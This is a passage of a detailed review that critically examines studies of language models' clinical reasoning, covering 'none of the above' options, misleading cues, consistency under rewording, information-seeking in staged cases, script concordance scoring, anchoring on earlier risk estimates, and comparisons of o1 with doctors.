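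Models may also have had little exposure to "none of the above" as an option. Tam and colleagues found it in only 2.5% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test. When they made it the right answer, the scores of 28 models typically fell by 30–50%. When they made it one of the wrong answers, scores hardly changed, so its presence alone doesn't explain the drop. Wording also matters. GPT-4o-mini was right 49% of the time when the option stated that none of the options were correct, but only 38% when it read "Answer not found".

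Tam and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on questions with a "none of the above" option. Its accuracy when that option was right rose from 29% to 58%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. The model hadn't become more knowledgeable, so part of its original failure was probably a habit of avoiding the option. But its accuracy when the option was wrong fell from 64% to 55%, so part of the improvement came from choosing the option more often. Averaged over both kinds of question with the option, accuracy rose by ten points.

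The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects that call for judgement. Models lost 18% of their score in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then check whether it is listed, whereas an ethics question requires it to compare the options. Many medical questions also require comparison, because they ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models choose the least wrong option, which would lead them to pick a wrong answer when the right one is missing. This strategy works well on an ordinary exam, but badly for a doctor who asks a model to choose between three diagnoses and has missed the right one.

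The odd format cannot explain why some models lost so much more than others, because all six models in Bedi and colleagues' study had the same unfamiliar option and the same prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4o lost 25 answers, while DeepSeek-R1 lost six. The most likely explanation is that the reasoning models more often worked out an answer before they compared it with the listed options. They may also be better at handling unusual instructions, and a test of 68 questions with two reasoning models can't rule that out.

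### Familiar cues that point to the wrong answer

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 new questions in which a familiar cue leads to the wrong answer. The set tests for the *Einstellung* effect, psychologists' term for getting stuck on a habitual method when the problem needs a different one. Some questions pair a standard cue with a fact that rules out the standard conclusion. Others put a test result just past the usual cut-off for treatment, in a patient for whom that cut-off doesn't apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, the options include seeking more information.

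One question describes a lethargic patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and who has no brain. Exam questions often mention an anticoagulant when the answer is a brain bleed, and one of the options fits that pattern. The missing brain is supposed to rule it out. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible because the patient's EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) was abnormal. But a patient without a brain could not have a normal EEG, so the abnormal result is not evidence of a bleed. The question also omits how long the patient has been lethargic. Lethargy could be the patient's usual state, so the right answer is to ask for more history before considering treatment.

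Kim and colleagues' argument that a patient with no brain can't have a brain bleed is weaker than it sounds. The diagnosis in question is intracranial haemorrhage, which covers bleeding anywhere inside the skull, and a living patient must have at least a brainstem. Asking about the lethargy first is still sensible, but a doctor who worried about a bleed would not be making a purely logical mistake.

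Another question, about a blood pressure reading in a patient with an amputated limb, gives a more convincing example of a model following a routine that no longer makes sense. OpenAI's o1 proposed the usual step of measuring again, but on the forehead, with special cuffs that do not exist. DeepSeek-R1 made the same error.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds per question, so they might have scored higher with more time. But five people are a small sample, and the questions exploit habits that Kim and colleagues expected models to have. Models might well outscore doctors on questions written to exploit doctors' habits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice, so the scores don't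 measure how often a model would fail on real patients.

A model can score low on mARC-QA for reasons other than the misleading cue. Three models trained specifically for medicine scored close to zero, well below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, because their answers went off topic.

The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20 and about 52% on the other 80, so different questions were evidently hard for it. Kim and colleagues argue that the 20 questions are sound because DeepSeek-R1 was usually either consistently right or consistently wrong on them, whereas ambiguous questions would produce scattered answers. This argument is weak, because if the answer key were wrong, a good model would give the better answer every time and be marked consistently wrong. More usefully, they inspected the eight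 questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 clearly missed, and found no systematic flaw.

Kim and colleagues estimated the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measuring how often the answers agreed. Even for the best models, the answers agreed far more often than they were right. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in small models, some of which gave the same wrong answer however the question was phrased. If a doctor rewords a question and gets the same answer, that does not confirm the answer is right.

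### Do answers survive a change of wording?

Consistency is still necessary, because a model that changes its answer when only the wording changes must be wrong at least once. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of each question. One was the original. The other six moved the right answer to position D, removed the option labels, used Roman numerals as labels, asked for the three wrong options, replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options", or gave no options at all. The table shows the three most reliable models, with the first column calculated from the paper's results.

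| Model | Average accuracy, other six versions | Accuracy, "None of the provided options" | Right on all seven | Same answer on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 64% | 58% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 64% | 54% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 55% | 46% | 51% |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that high accuracy hides low reliability, since GPT-5-mini averages 84% over the seven versions but gets only 58% of questions right in every one. However, a model can't get more questions right in all seven versions than it gets right in the hardest one, which for GPT-5-mini is "None of the provided options", at 64%. Of the questions it got right in that version, it got about nine in ten right in all the others too. Most of its apparent unreliability therefore comes from the one alteration whose fairness is in doubt, and much less comes from new labels or a new order.

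The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of the changes. The reasoning models ran at settings that let their answers vary between runs, and each model answered each version only once, so some answers would have changed even if Cocchieri and colleagues had asked the identical question seven times. They also limited how long these models could reason, to save money. Medical training did not clearly help. Of three small medical models, one was right on all seven versions more often than the general model it was built from, and two were right less often.

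Cocchieri and colleagues found better evidence of shortcuts when they deleted the questions and showed the three models only the answer options. The models still picked the right option about 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They must have used cues in the options, such as their style or which of them overlap. *The illusion of readiness* (2025) similarly found that leading models often answered image questions correctly after the image was removed. These results show that a model can answer correctly without understanding the case, but not that models ignore the case when it is provided.

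Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, used 512 diagnostic cases without answer options, which avoided the problems such options cause. They rewrote the cases in a less formal style, introduced common medical abbreviations, or scattered ten medically irrelevant sentences through the text. Clinicians checked a tenth of the rewritten cases and a tenth of those with irrelevant sentences, and agreed that the changes should not affect the diagnosis. This study comes closest to changing a question without changing its medical content.

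The irrelevant sentences did the most harm, cutting the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 38.9% to 29.5%. Blank space of the same length had no effect, so the sentences' content caused the drop, not their length. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B lost little accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 also handled the abbreviations and the new style well. If large models mainly matched the surface of the text, these changes should have hurt their accuracy much more. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 model on general questions. Its larger models also gave more consistent answers across paraphrases, and letting a model reason at length made its answers more consistent still, though many continued to change.

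*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tests altered versions of only the questions that a model originally got right, so that missing knowledge can't explain a later failure. This doesn't fully rule out missing knowledge, because some of the original right answers will have been lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to 75 questions out of 100 and guesses the other 25 from four options each, it gets about 81 right. When it guesses again on the altered versions, it will get about 6% of those 81 wrong, even if its reasoning is stable.

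### Do current models still fail?

The scores from Bedi and colleagues and from mARC-QA are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published mARC-QA results for newer ones. Ordinary exam questions have become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. GPT-5 scored 95.6% on unaltered MedQA questions in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*.

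Models from late 2025 still had trouble rejecting every option. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on two exam collections and on difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA, which ask what the doctor should do next. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer, GPT-5.2 Chat chose that option in about 50% of the JAMA cases and GPT-4o in about 30%. The newer model did better on this measure, although Guo and colleagues write that the newest models show the least humility.

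These percentages probably overstate the fault. Guo and colleagues did not examine how close the wrong options came to the right one, and a question about the next step can have more than one defensible answer. In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician rejected 32 of 100 altered questions. The wording of the option again made a large difference. GPT-5.2 Chat chose it in only 25% of the JAMA cases when it was worded "I don't know", and in 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". A lack of medical knowledge can't explain the difference, because the cases were the same. This result also fits Tahermazandarani and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 rarely chose "Insufficient information".

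Asking models to reason step by step raised the average rate of choosing "None of the above" in the JAMA cases by only 2.4 points, and it lowered GPT-5.2 Chat's accuracy by 13 points when the right answer was available. Since a prompt alone doesn't reproduce the advantage DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had in Bedi and colleagues' test, that advantage probably came from their training.

More reasoning doesn't always protect newer models from misleading text either. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) adds false medical statements to questions, which is a harsher test than rewording because the model has to reject a false claim. With one type of misleading statement, GPT-5.4 was misled 39.6% of the time without reasoning and 36.1% with a medium amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.7% with little reasoning to 65.0% with a lot, although its accuracy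 on the unaltered questions was slightly higher.

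## Do the models seek enough evidence and change their minds when they should?

An exam question supplies every relevant finding at once, whereas a doctor starts with a few symptoms, lists the diseases that could cause them, chooses tests and revises the list as results arrive. When researchers make language models work in this order, the models often fail to request useful data, and their later estimates can shift towards earlier ones even though the evidence is the same. The models do respond to evidence, however, and some of the worst published figures depend heavily on how researchers scored the answers.

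### The first list of possible diagnoses

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports the staged study at Mass General Brigham that Fierce Healthcare covered. The study tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models had to give a differential diagnosis, choose tests, name the final diagnosis, plan treatment and answer miscellaneous questions. Medical students compared the answers with the manual's key.

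Rao and colleagues count an answer as a failure unless it is fully correct. By that standard, every model failed on more than 80% of the differential diagnoses but on less than 40% of the final ones. The abstract, quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *New Study on AI Clinical Decision Making*, gives failure rates of 90–100% and 9–39%. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time. That conflicts with a failure rate of up to 39%, which would mean the worst model was right only 61% of the time.

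Full correctness is a much harsher standard for a list than for a single diagnosis. The model has to include every disease in the answer key and leave out every wrong option. Suppose a question offers ten diseases, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$$

so it fails on 80% of the lists. A model that judges each disease correctly 95% of the time still fails on 40%. Doctors might fail often too, but Rao and colleagues did not test any.

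Their other measure is much kinder to the same answers. PrIME-LLM combines the five kinds of question into one score. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy for each kind on one of five axes, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. With the accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the plot, this comes to

$$PrIME = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

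Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.78. If it had earned only 20% of the credit for differential diagnosis and been perfect at everything else, it would have scored (3 + 2 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68, so the score must include partial credit. If Grok 4's accuracy on the other four kinds of question was 90%, it earned about 82% of the credit for its differential diagnoses, and most of what it included on its lists or left off them was apparently right.

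Rao and colleagues' PrIME-LLM scores ranged more widely (0.64 to 0.78) than overall accuracy (0.81 to 0.90), mostly because of the score's formula. A model with the same accuracy on all five kinds of question has a score equal to its accuracy squared, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The models also rank almost identically on the two measures, so these results give little support to the argument by Rao and colleagues that PrIME-LLM captures differences that are not visible in overall accuracy.

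Differential diagnosis was still the models' weakest skill. In Rao and colleagues' regression on all the answers, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnoses than for final ones. They attribute the gap to premature closure, writing that clinicians preserve uncertainty while models settle on one answer too early. The failure rate can't show this, because a list with one disease too many counts as a failure, just as a list with only one disease does. They also present no data to support the comparison with clinicians.

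Two features of the experiment affect how well its results apply to current use. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off. This probably lowered some scores, since models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, compared with 0.67 for the others. The cases are also freely available online, so some models may have seen them in training, which would have raised their scores.

The strong final diagnoses came after the cases had supplied the decisive results. Mass General Brigham's press release points out that the models received the next batch of information even if they had failed the previous step. A model that would have ordered the wrong test therefore got the right result anyway. Doctors get no such help, and neither would a model that had to run the work-up itself, which is worth remembering when models given text descriptions of every stage outperform doctors, as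 in the research behind Science News' *Can AI help doctors avoid missed diagnoses?*

### Choosing what to ask for

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave the models data only on request. Their test, OncoRounds, consists of 20 invented cases of blood cancer, which a specialist wrote and seven others reviewed. The three rounds of each case cover a first outpatient visit, a work-up on the ward and a detailed analysis of the cancer's genes and chromosomes. In each round, the model could request one item at a time in its own words, or stop and commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

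Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the 32 models, at 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B had the worst, at 40.2%. Each score is the average of three marks, for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment, with half credit for partly correct answers, so it is not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini voted on the marks, which agreed well with a specialist's but were slightly stricter. Averaged over all models, the marks were 67% for diagnosis, 59% for treatment and 44% for alternatives. Rao and colleagues also found that models were weak on alternatives, but Braitsch and colleagues warn that this mark is the most subjective of the three.

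The models obtained 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third and last. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the third. Across all rounds, about 40% of requests produced nothing because they were invalid, too vague or premature. The low share in the last round matters, even though a good doctor doesn't order every test, because the unrequested items included the genetic results that determine the exact type of cancer and the choice of treatment. Several models asked for one or two items and then committed to an answer.

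Models that obtained more of the data also scored higher (R = 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models were limited mainly by failing to seek information, not by a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation can't establish this, because a model with more knowledge of blood cancer is also better at choosing what data to request. Giving the same models all the data at the start would separate the two explanations. If a model then reached a diagnosis it had previously missed, it had the knowledge but had failed to request the data. The experiment didn't include this test, so it shows that the models requested too little data but not how many of their errors this caused.

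The evidence for anchoring is weaker than it first appears. Braitsch and colleagues followed 630 model-case pairs from the first round to the last. Of the 323 diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round, 65.6% were still not fully correct in the last. The table also includes the diagnoses that were fully correct in the first round.

| First-round diagnosis | Fully correct in last round | Not fully correct in last round |
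|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (307) | 151 (49%) | 156 (51%) |
| Not fully correct (323) | 111 (34%) | 212 (66%) |

About half the diagnoses that started out correct were also not fully correct at the end. The standard had risen, since "acute myeloid leukaemia" might be a good answer on the first day but only a partial one once the genetic results are available. The final diagnosis was fully correct 49% of the time when the first was correct and 34% of the time when it was not. Anchoring does not explain all of that 15-point difference, because weak models and hard cases tend to produce errors in both rounds. Braitsch and colleagues write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but by their own counts the rates are 66% and 49%.

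In one case, the models first diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder in which the bone marrow makes defective blood cells, and then correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia. They got only partial credit because they left out the leukaemia's full genetic classification. Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that most of the apparent deterioration was of this kind, and they describe it as anchoring on a level of detail. Premature closure seems a better name, because the models changed their minds but then stopped too soon. Leaving out the detail could still harm a patient whose treatment depends on it.

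The stronger models recovered from most of their early mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they suggest that not every language model is bound to stick to its first idea. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' failures to those of inexperienced doctors, but no doctors worked through the cases.

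### Why incomplete work-ups came with good explanations

Seventeen of the models wrote out full reasoning traces, the intermediate steps before an answer. Braitsch and colleagues graded 1,008 of these with an adapted version of R-IDEA, a 10-point rubric for how well clinicians document their reasoning. The rubric gives up to four points for a summary of the patient's findings, two for the differential diagnosis, two for explaining how the findings support it, and two for considering alternatives. The traces averaged 8.2, and 91% scored six or more, the threshold for high-quality reasoning.

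Many traces passed because the rubric gives points for a good account of the evidence at hand, but none for obtaining missing evidence or reaching the right conclusion. A trace can summarise the blood results accurately, explain why they suggest leukaemia, discuss two other diseases and earn full marks, even if the model never requested the genetic test that would have settled the diagnosis. A trace can even pass with no marks for the differential diagnosis or alternatives if it gets full marks for the summary and explanation. Most models' traces became longer and scored slightly higher in the last round, when the models requested the least data.

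The grades may also be too high. Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the traces, was the best-scoring model in the test, and Claude models took first and third place on the rubric. Braitsch and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 50 grades themselves, which gives some protection against bias towards reasoning that resembles the grader's own.

Claude Opus 4.6 also searched the traces for reasoning errors and found them in only 8.8%. The most common were premature closure, anchoring and "search satisficing", which means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. Braitsch and colleagues call these the dominant failure modes, but that is true only among the few errors the grader found. The count excludes incomplete work-ups, missed findings and wrong diagnoses, which the researchers measured separately. The grader also judged each trace by the information the model had at the time,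 so a trace could be counted as error-free even if the model never asked for the genetic results.

Braitsch and colleagues contradict themselves on whether models with better traces are more accurate. They write in the abstract that trace quality "decorrelated from accuracy", but their results show a positive correlation (R = 0.56) across the 17 models. The correlation is better evidence than the wording of the abstract. Models with better traces tended to be more accurate, and differences in trace quality account for about 31% of the variation in accuracy between models (0.56² = 0.31).

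That might help a hospital choose between models, but it doesn't show a doctor whether to believe a particular answer. A model whose traces are better than other models' on average may still write traces that are no better when its answer is right than when it is wrong. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 out of 10 for its reasoning and 56% for its answers. A doctor who reads one of its traces would do better to check which tests the model never requested than to rely on how good the explanation seems.

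### How far should one finding move a diagnosis?

A script concordance test isolates the step of revising a diagnostic judgment in light of new evidence. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new finding, and asks how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis. Answers run from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely), and a panel of physicians sets the standard, as *ER-Reason* (2025) describes.

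Because experts disagree, several answers can earn credit. Under the usual scoring, the panel's most popular answer earns one point. Any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. In an invented example, ten experts consider a patient with chest pain who may have a blood clot in the lung. One question adds that the patient recently took a long flight, and another adds that the patient has a swollen, painful calf.

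| Answer | Votes, long flight | Credit | Votes, swollen calf | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.20 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 750 questions from ten collections in several countries. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. The scoring gives partial credit, so 67.8% doesn't mean that o3 agreed with most of the panel on two thirds of the questions. Across the ten collections, 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists) had taken the tests. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but scored lower than senior residents and attending physicians.

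The models chose −2 and +2 too often. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible. The scores only partly support that suggestion. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored higher than o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%), but o3, a reasoning model, scored higher than all four. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models, and its one reasoning model, o1-preview, scored lower than GPT-4o. The case against reasoning models therefore looked stronger before the study included o3.

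By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 did far better than GPT-4o on Bedi and colleagues' altered exam questions. Working out a diagnosis without help from the answer options is evidently a different skill from judging how much one more fact should count, so a hospital can't infer a model's skill at one from a test of the other.

In 2013, before anyone gave these tests to language models, Lineberry and colleagues objected that the scoring rewards people for avoiding the ends of the scale. In the example, someone who answers +2 to both questions earns 1.5 points, while someone who answers +1 to both earns 1.8, even though both are right about the direction and the panel chose +2 nearly as often as +1 (8 votes against 10). This happens because experts who disagree with a most popular answer of +2 can only choose something lower, so +1 usually earns a good share of the credit. Experts who disagree with a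 most popular answer of +1 can choose something higher or lower.

The objection weakens the comparison with doctors. If doctors learn to use the middle of the scale and models don't, doctors will score higher even when both interpret the finding equally well. "Much more likely" may also represent a smaller change in probability in the models' answers than in the experts'. Rescoring the test with every −2 changed to −1 and every +2 to +1 would show how much of the gap comes from the models' extreme ratings. Asking for probabilities before and after the finding would be better, because a figure like 60% leaves less room for interpretation.

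In ICT&Health's *Study* (2025), McCoy reports that models tried to explain the significance of "red herrings", irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians quickly dismiss. A tendency to choose extreme answers would not fully account for this error, because the right answer to such a question is 0 and even +1 is wrong. This seems the study's most worrying result for ordinary practice, where a patient's record contains far more irrelevant facts than a vignette does. It also fits Cai and colleagues' finding that irrelevant sentences reduced a small model's accuracy.

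Answers are scored against the panel's opinion rather than what turned out to be wrong with the patient, so a model that judged a finding better than the experts would lose points for it.

### When an earlier estimate stays in the record

Software that follows a patient over several days may give a model its own previous assessment and the latest results. The model then doesn't have to start afresh each time, but an early mistake can influence later estimates. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this effect using the intensive-care records of 2,000 patients, half of whom later needed a mechanical ventilator. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing one within the next day, at up to four points in the first 24 hours.

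They first checked whether estimates responded to new evidence. They kept the previous assessment fixed and made the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen and need for extra oxygen better or worse by three different amounts. The table gives the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points, for their main model, Qwen3-8B.

| Size of the change | Breathing worse | Breathing better |
|---|---|---|
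| Subtle | +16 | −12 |
| Moderate | +31 | −19 |
| Strong | +45 | −26 |

The estimate moved in the right direction at least 97% of the time when the patient got worse and at least 87% of the time when the patient improved. When Zeng and Zhang repeated the old measurements, the estimate hardly moved. This result is better than the study's title suggests, and a model that ignored new evidence could not have produced it.

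Zeng and Zhang regard the stronger reaction to bad news as a fault, since a model that responds less to improvement may keep its risk estimate for a recovering patient too high. They show that the difference persists for moderate and strong changes, even after allowing for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. But the good and bad news may not have been equally strong. The strong version changed blood oxygen by seven percentage points within physiological limits. A patient at 96% can fall to 89% but can't rise above 100%, and a patient who gets no extra oxygen can't need less of it. Even where the numbers match, a doctor may learn more from a drop from normal to dangerous oxygen levels than from the reverse change. Without the patients' real risks, the experiment can't show which reaction was out of proportion.

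In the experiment on earlier estimates, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data identical and changed only the risk attributed to a previous assessment. Raising that risk from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. The effect was 24 points when they repeated the experiment with a different outcome, the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

Whether 26 points is too much depends on what the earlier number represents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the earlier estimate matter a great deal:

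$$\text{new odds} = \text{earlier odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the new findings are among patients who will need a ventilator than among those who won't. With a ratio of 2, an earlier risk estimate of 10% becomes 18%, and one of 90% becomes 95%. A reasoner who treated the earlier estimate as reliable, separate information would give final estimates 77 points apart, while one who considered it worthless would give the same estimate both times.

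In this experiment, the models should have given the earlier estimate little or no weight. Each record summarised the previous 24 hours, and every assessment took place within 24 hours of admission to intensive care, so the current record already covered nearly everything an earlier assessment could have used. Giving weight to the earlier estimate therefore means counting the same evidence twice. Zeng and Zhang also left the rest of the previous assessment blank, so the estimate came with no reasons. Even so, when the earlier estimate was changed, Qwen3-8B's own estimates moved by about a third as much.

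Qwen3-8B's estimates were slightly less accurate when it saw its real earlier assessments. Seeing them increased the error of 46% of later estimates, reduced it for 30% and made no difference to the rest, and the average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Anchoring may not be the main cause, because seeing an earlier assessment also raised the estimated risk by 9.5 points on average. Half the patients never needed a ventilator, and many of the others did not need one within the next day, so raising all the estimates would by itself increase the average error. A uniform rise of 9.5 points would account for the whole increase if ventilation followed within a day of about 31% of the assessments.

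Telling the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date reduced that assessment's influence by 1.3 points but increased the average error by another 0.4. Zeng and Zhang had more success with a rule that lets the earlier assessment influence the new one only when measured changes in the patient's breathing justify it, though the rule accepted very few revisions.

All eight models in the study were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all became less accurate when shown their previous assessments. Their average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 points, most for Qwen3-8B. Larger models were less prone to harmful changes in the Qwen and Mistral families, but slightly more prone in MedGemma, a family of medical models. Zeng and Zhang tested made-up earlier risk assessments only on Qwen3-8B, with its visible reasoning switched off.

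Qwen3-8B also predicted the risk very poorly. Its AUROC without any earlier assessment was 0.545, barely better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. A model that extracts so little from the current data may depend more on a number in the record than a stronger model would. The 26 points are good evidence that an earlier estimate can distort a later one, but they don't reliably indicate how much it would distort the estimates of the models that doctors now consult.

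## Why do some studies find AI better than doctors, and have newer models fixed the faults?

In the strongest study in AI's favour, a language model and two senior doctors read the same written records of emergency patients, and the model listed the right diagnosis more often. It still missed the diagnosis in a third of patients on arrival, and it never had to decide what to ask. Its success therefore doesn't contradict the failures described in the previous sections. Newer models are more accurate, but there is much less evidence that they are better calibrated or better at seeking missing information.

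### Where the model beat doctors

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models. One used 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, part of a series that researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. The o1-preview model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of the cases and put it first in 52%. It may have seen some of the cases in training. It scored 79.8% on cases from before its training cut-off and 73.5% on later ones. The percentages imply that only 34 cases were later, which is too few to rule out some help from memory, but memory can't explain most of the score.

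Another experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At three stages of each patient's care, o1 and two senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell whether a person or a model had written a list. The table shows how many patients had the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, on the list.

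| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

This result is hard to dismiss, because the patients were real, the records were not tidied up for the test, and the model and the doctors had the same limit on the length of their lists. The model beat the better doctor by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages.

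The model also missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients at triage, so a model's high failure rate doesn't mean that doctors would do better. No doctors took part in Rao and colleagues' study or in OncoRounds, so they might not have done better there either. Other tests did include doctors, who outperformed the models on mARC-QA and on script concordance tests.

The most quoted result comes from five written cases with questions about what to do next. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with conventional resources. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reported 86% for o1-preview. The model also got full marks for 78 of 80 written explanations, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. But these explanations were marked with the R-IDEA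 rubric, and in OncoRounds, incomplete work-ups scored highly on an adapted version of it.

In two experiments, the model's lead over doctors was not statistically significant. In one of them, which used six previously unpublished diagnostic cases, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. The estimated lead was 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 41. Six cases are too few to establish either that the model was better or that the two were equally good.

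o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors or GPT-4 at listing the possible diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Given the first information about a patient, it included a median of 92% of them, but in a quarter of its answers it included 62% or less. A model can therefore be very good at finding the right diagnosis and still leave out dangerous alternatives.

### Which explanations hold up?

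The critic allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring of the management cases favours long answers. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for needless tests. Ordering an abdominal CT scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. In the journal-case experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, and the graders still marked the plan "helpful".

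This probably inflated the 55-point gap between o1-preview and the doctors, though it is hard to say by how much. GPT-4 can also write long lists, yet it scored only eight points more than the doctors. Perhaps o1-preview's answers were even longer. The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from an earlier study, so o1-preview's graders may also have been more generous. Regrading all the answers together, with a penalty for needless tests, would separate these explanations.

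Long lists also have some value. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 4,249 management decisions in which 76.6% of the models' errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A rubric that rewards thoroughness measures something important, but it should also penalize unnecessary medical tests.

List length can't explain much of the emergency result, because no list could have more than five diagnoses. allenlimd writes that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list for 67.1% of patients at triage, but that figure is the share of patients for whom o1 listed a correct or very close diagnosis in any position.

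The choice of doctors could explain part of the emergency result. Both were specialists in internal medicine, and emergency doctors might have done better at triage, though nobody has tested that with these patients. Two doctors are also a small sample. At admission, their scores differed by seven patients, while the model's score was only two patients higher than the better doctor's.

Another explanation is that the model was given the evidence and did not have to collect it. This was true even of the emergency results at triage, where the records contained least and the model's lead was largest. A nurse had already decided what to write down, and neither the model nor the doctors could ask the patient for more.

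The best test of this explanation is to give the same models different amounts of the same patient's history. Sivanathan and colleagues describe such a test, using 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. With a complete history, the models identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the history was only 20% complete, the models recognised in just 13.8% of cases that they could not yet decide, compared with 5.2% when it was complete, and their lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer. The patients were simulated, but this is direct evidence that success with complete cases doesn't carry over to incomplete ones.

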